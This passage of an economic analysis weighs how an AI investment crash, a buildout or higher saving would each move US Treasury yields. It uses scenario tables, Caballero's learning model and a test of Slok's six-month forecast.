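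The market moves on October 15 show why no single row of the table is enough to tell the effects apart. By Yardeni's figures, the 2-year yield fell only slightly, to 4.77%, while longer yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point. The yield curve became flatter and distant forward rates fell, as the saving argument predicts, but technology shares and AI companies' bonds fell too. The high inflation figures probably kept the 2-year yield up, because they gave the Fed a reason to keep raising rates.

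Watching share prices and yields together for longer than a day helps tell the effects apart. If good news about AI makes owners richer and leads investors to expect more saving, AI shares should rise while yields fall. Instead, by late October, AI shares and the 10-year yield had moved in the same direction for nine weeks in a row, the longest run since ChatGPT's release, according to 鲍's *AI“跌倒”，美债“吃饱”！全球“资本争夺战”，市场给出答案*. That fits the view that an AI boom raises rates and a bust lowers them.

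It isn't strong evidence, though. If shares and yields moved independently, with an even chance of moving in the same direction each week, nine or more such weeks in a row would occur in about one in six 200-week periods.

### Cases the table cannot separate

When workers who fear AI save more and spend less, shares in retailers and carmakers fall, as do TIPS yields, and investors come to expect rate cuts. A flight out of technology shares has much the same effects. A rise in household saving rates could point to worried workers if it came before a recession. Once people are losing jobs, saving rates often rise whatever caused the recession.

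Stronger public finances look like higher saving in nearly every row of the table. Forward rates include the term premium, so a fall in the 5y5y rate can't show on its own whether investors expect more saving or feel safer lending to the government. The price of insurance against a US default helps a little in telling the two apart.

Two of the columns can also apply at once, in the case the IMF warned about in April, where AI works but competition keeps profits low. Shares would fall and credit spreads would widen, as in a flight to safety, while cheaper AI services slowed inflation. Breakeven inflation would fall for both reasons.

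Finally, investors may buy Treasuries during a sell-off for reasons that have little to do with AI. In October, trend-following funds had a lot of Treasuries to buy back because their bets against Treasuries had reached 87% of the maximum size, 鲍 reports. Some of the $58 billion that flowed into bond funds that month came from people who wanted to lock in a high yield. A forced purchase happens once, so waiting a few weeks can help rule it out.

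### One effect after the other

A crash and a high-saving economy could both happen, several years apart. The table shows how many basis points the 10-year yield would be from its level without AI, using the same changes in short rates as before. It assumes that investors foresee the whole path.

| Sequence | At once | Two years later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash only | −60 | 0 | 0 |
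| Higher saving only | −25 | −35 | −50 |
| Crash, then higher saving | −85 | −35 | −50 |
| High rates during the buildout, then higher saving | +25 | −5 | −50 |

In the third row, the 10-year yield rises by half a percentage point over the two years after the crash, which would look like an ordinary recovery. The sign of higher saving is that the yield stops rising before it reaches its old level. That sign isn't conclusive, because the yield also stayed below its old level after the internet bust, when foreign governments were buying huge amounts of Treasuries.

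But investors are unlikely to foresee the whole path. If at the time of the crash they don't expect the extra saving, the 10-year yield falls by 60 basis points, recovers, and then falls again years later.

The crash could also prevent the high-saving economy from developing. In Caballero's model, if investors lose their optimism before the buildout passes a critical point, the economy goes back to its old state, with less capital and higher returns.

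How long the optimism lasts therefore matters as much as how strong it is. Investors in the model believe that capital earns an extra return x, and they revise this belief down as the return fails to appear:

xₜ = x₀/(1 + h₀t)

Here t is the time in years, x₀ is the extra return investors expect at the start, and h₀ measures how quickly they learn. Suppose one group starts out expecting an extra four percentage points and learns quickly (h₀ = 0.5), while another expects only two extra points but learns slowly (h₀ = 0.1). After a little more than three years, the second group is more optimistic. A weaker belief that fades slowly could therefore carry the buildout past the critical point when a stronger one that fades quickly would not.

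Physical capital may depreciate faster after an AI crash than the model implies. Caballero's example assumes capital depreciates 5% a year, so 86% would remain after three years without investment. If AI chips lost 20% of their usefulness each year, only about half would remain. Buildings and power connections last much longer, so companies could restart for less than they first spent. Still, a slump of several years would undo much of the buildout, making a return to the old economy more likely.

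A crash that stopped the buildout could raise the longest yields. Suppose investors had already lowered their forecasts of short rates after year five by half a point because they expected higher saving. If the crash made them abandon that forecast, the 30-year yield would rise by 42 basis points, and the Fed's cuts would offset only 20 of that, leaving a net rise of 22. The 10-year yield would still fall by 35 basis points, because the Fed's cuts would lower it by 60 and the abandoned forecast would raise it by only 25. The upward slope of real yields suggests that investors haven't priced in much future saving, so this outcome isn't likely now, but it could become a risk later if they do.

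### Slok's six months

Slok's window ends in late February 2027, 12 weeks after the market close of December 4. Twelve weeks is long enough for a flight to safety but too short for national saving to change, so if AI succeeds, any effect on interest rates by then would depend on what investors expect.

Suppose good news in January convinced every bond investor that rates would be lower from year six on, by about 0.4 percentage points as in Caballero's example or 0.8 as in Fornaro and Wolf's. The 10-year yield would drop by half as much, 20 to 40 basis points, from 5.02% to between 4.6% and 4.8%, which is about where it stood when Slok wrote the note. For the yield to fall by a full percentage point, investors would have to expect short rates to be two points lower from year six on. And news good enough to persuade them would probably also lead companies to build more data centers, which would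 raise rates in the meantime.

Slok's argument about what would happen if AI succeeds relies more on falling prices than on saving, and prices could respond sooner. But the October and November inflation figures were high. According to the news agency InfoQuest, analysts still expected the Fed to raise rates at its December meeting even after the government reported on December 4 that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. Forecasters had predicted a gain of 92,000.

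The crash scenario fits the window better than the productivity boom does, but the crash would have to come soon and be fast. In 2000, the Nasdaq took nine months to lose half its value, and the 10-year yield took as long to fall by a percentage point. In the Fed's 2026 stress test, the yield falls that much in one quarter, but share prices fall 39% in the same quarter. If share prices began a slower decline in January, Slok could be right about AI and Treasuries and the 10-year yield could still be above 4.5% at the end of February.

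Slok expects investors to make up their minds about AI within the window, and they can do so quickly. In October, McElligott took about 48 hours to go from calling the rise in Treasury prices mechanical to calling it a growth scare. But three weeks later investors were worrying about rate increases again, so any conclusion they reach about AI in February could be just as short-lived.

The buildout could also continue. Three days before publishing the note, Slok discussed the threat AI borrowing poses to the US bond market on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* If companies are still borrowing heavily in February and investors are still undecided, that borrowing will keep some upward pressure on yields.

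A lower 10-year yield at the end of February would not by itself prove Slok right. Brent crude oil fell from $114 a barrel in late October to about $94 on November 12. If oil keeps getting cheaper and the Fed stops raising rates, the yield could fall well below its August level whether or not AI has any effect. Breakeven inflation and near forward rates would then fall while credit spreads stayed steady, much as they would under AI-driven disinflation. To attribute the drop to AI, an investor would need to see inflation slowing in the industries that use AI most, and not mainly in gasoline.
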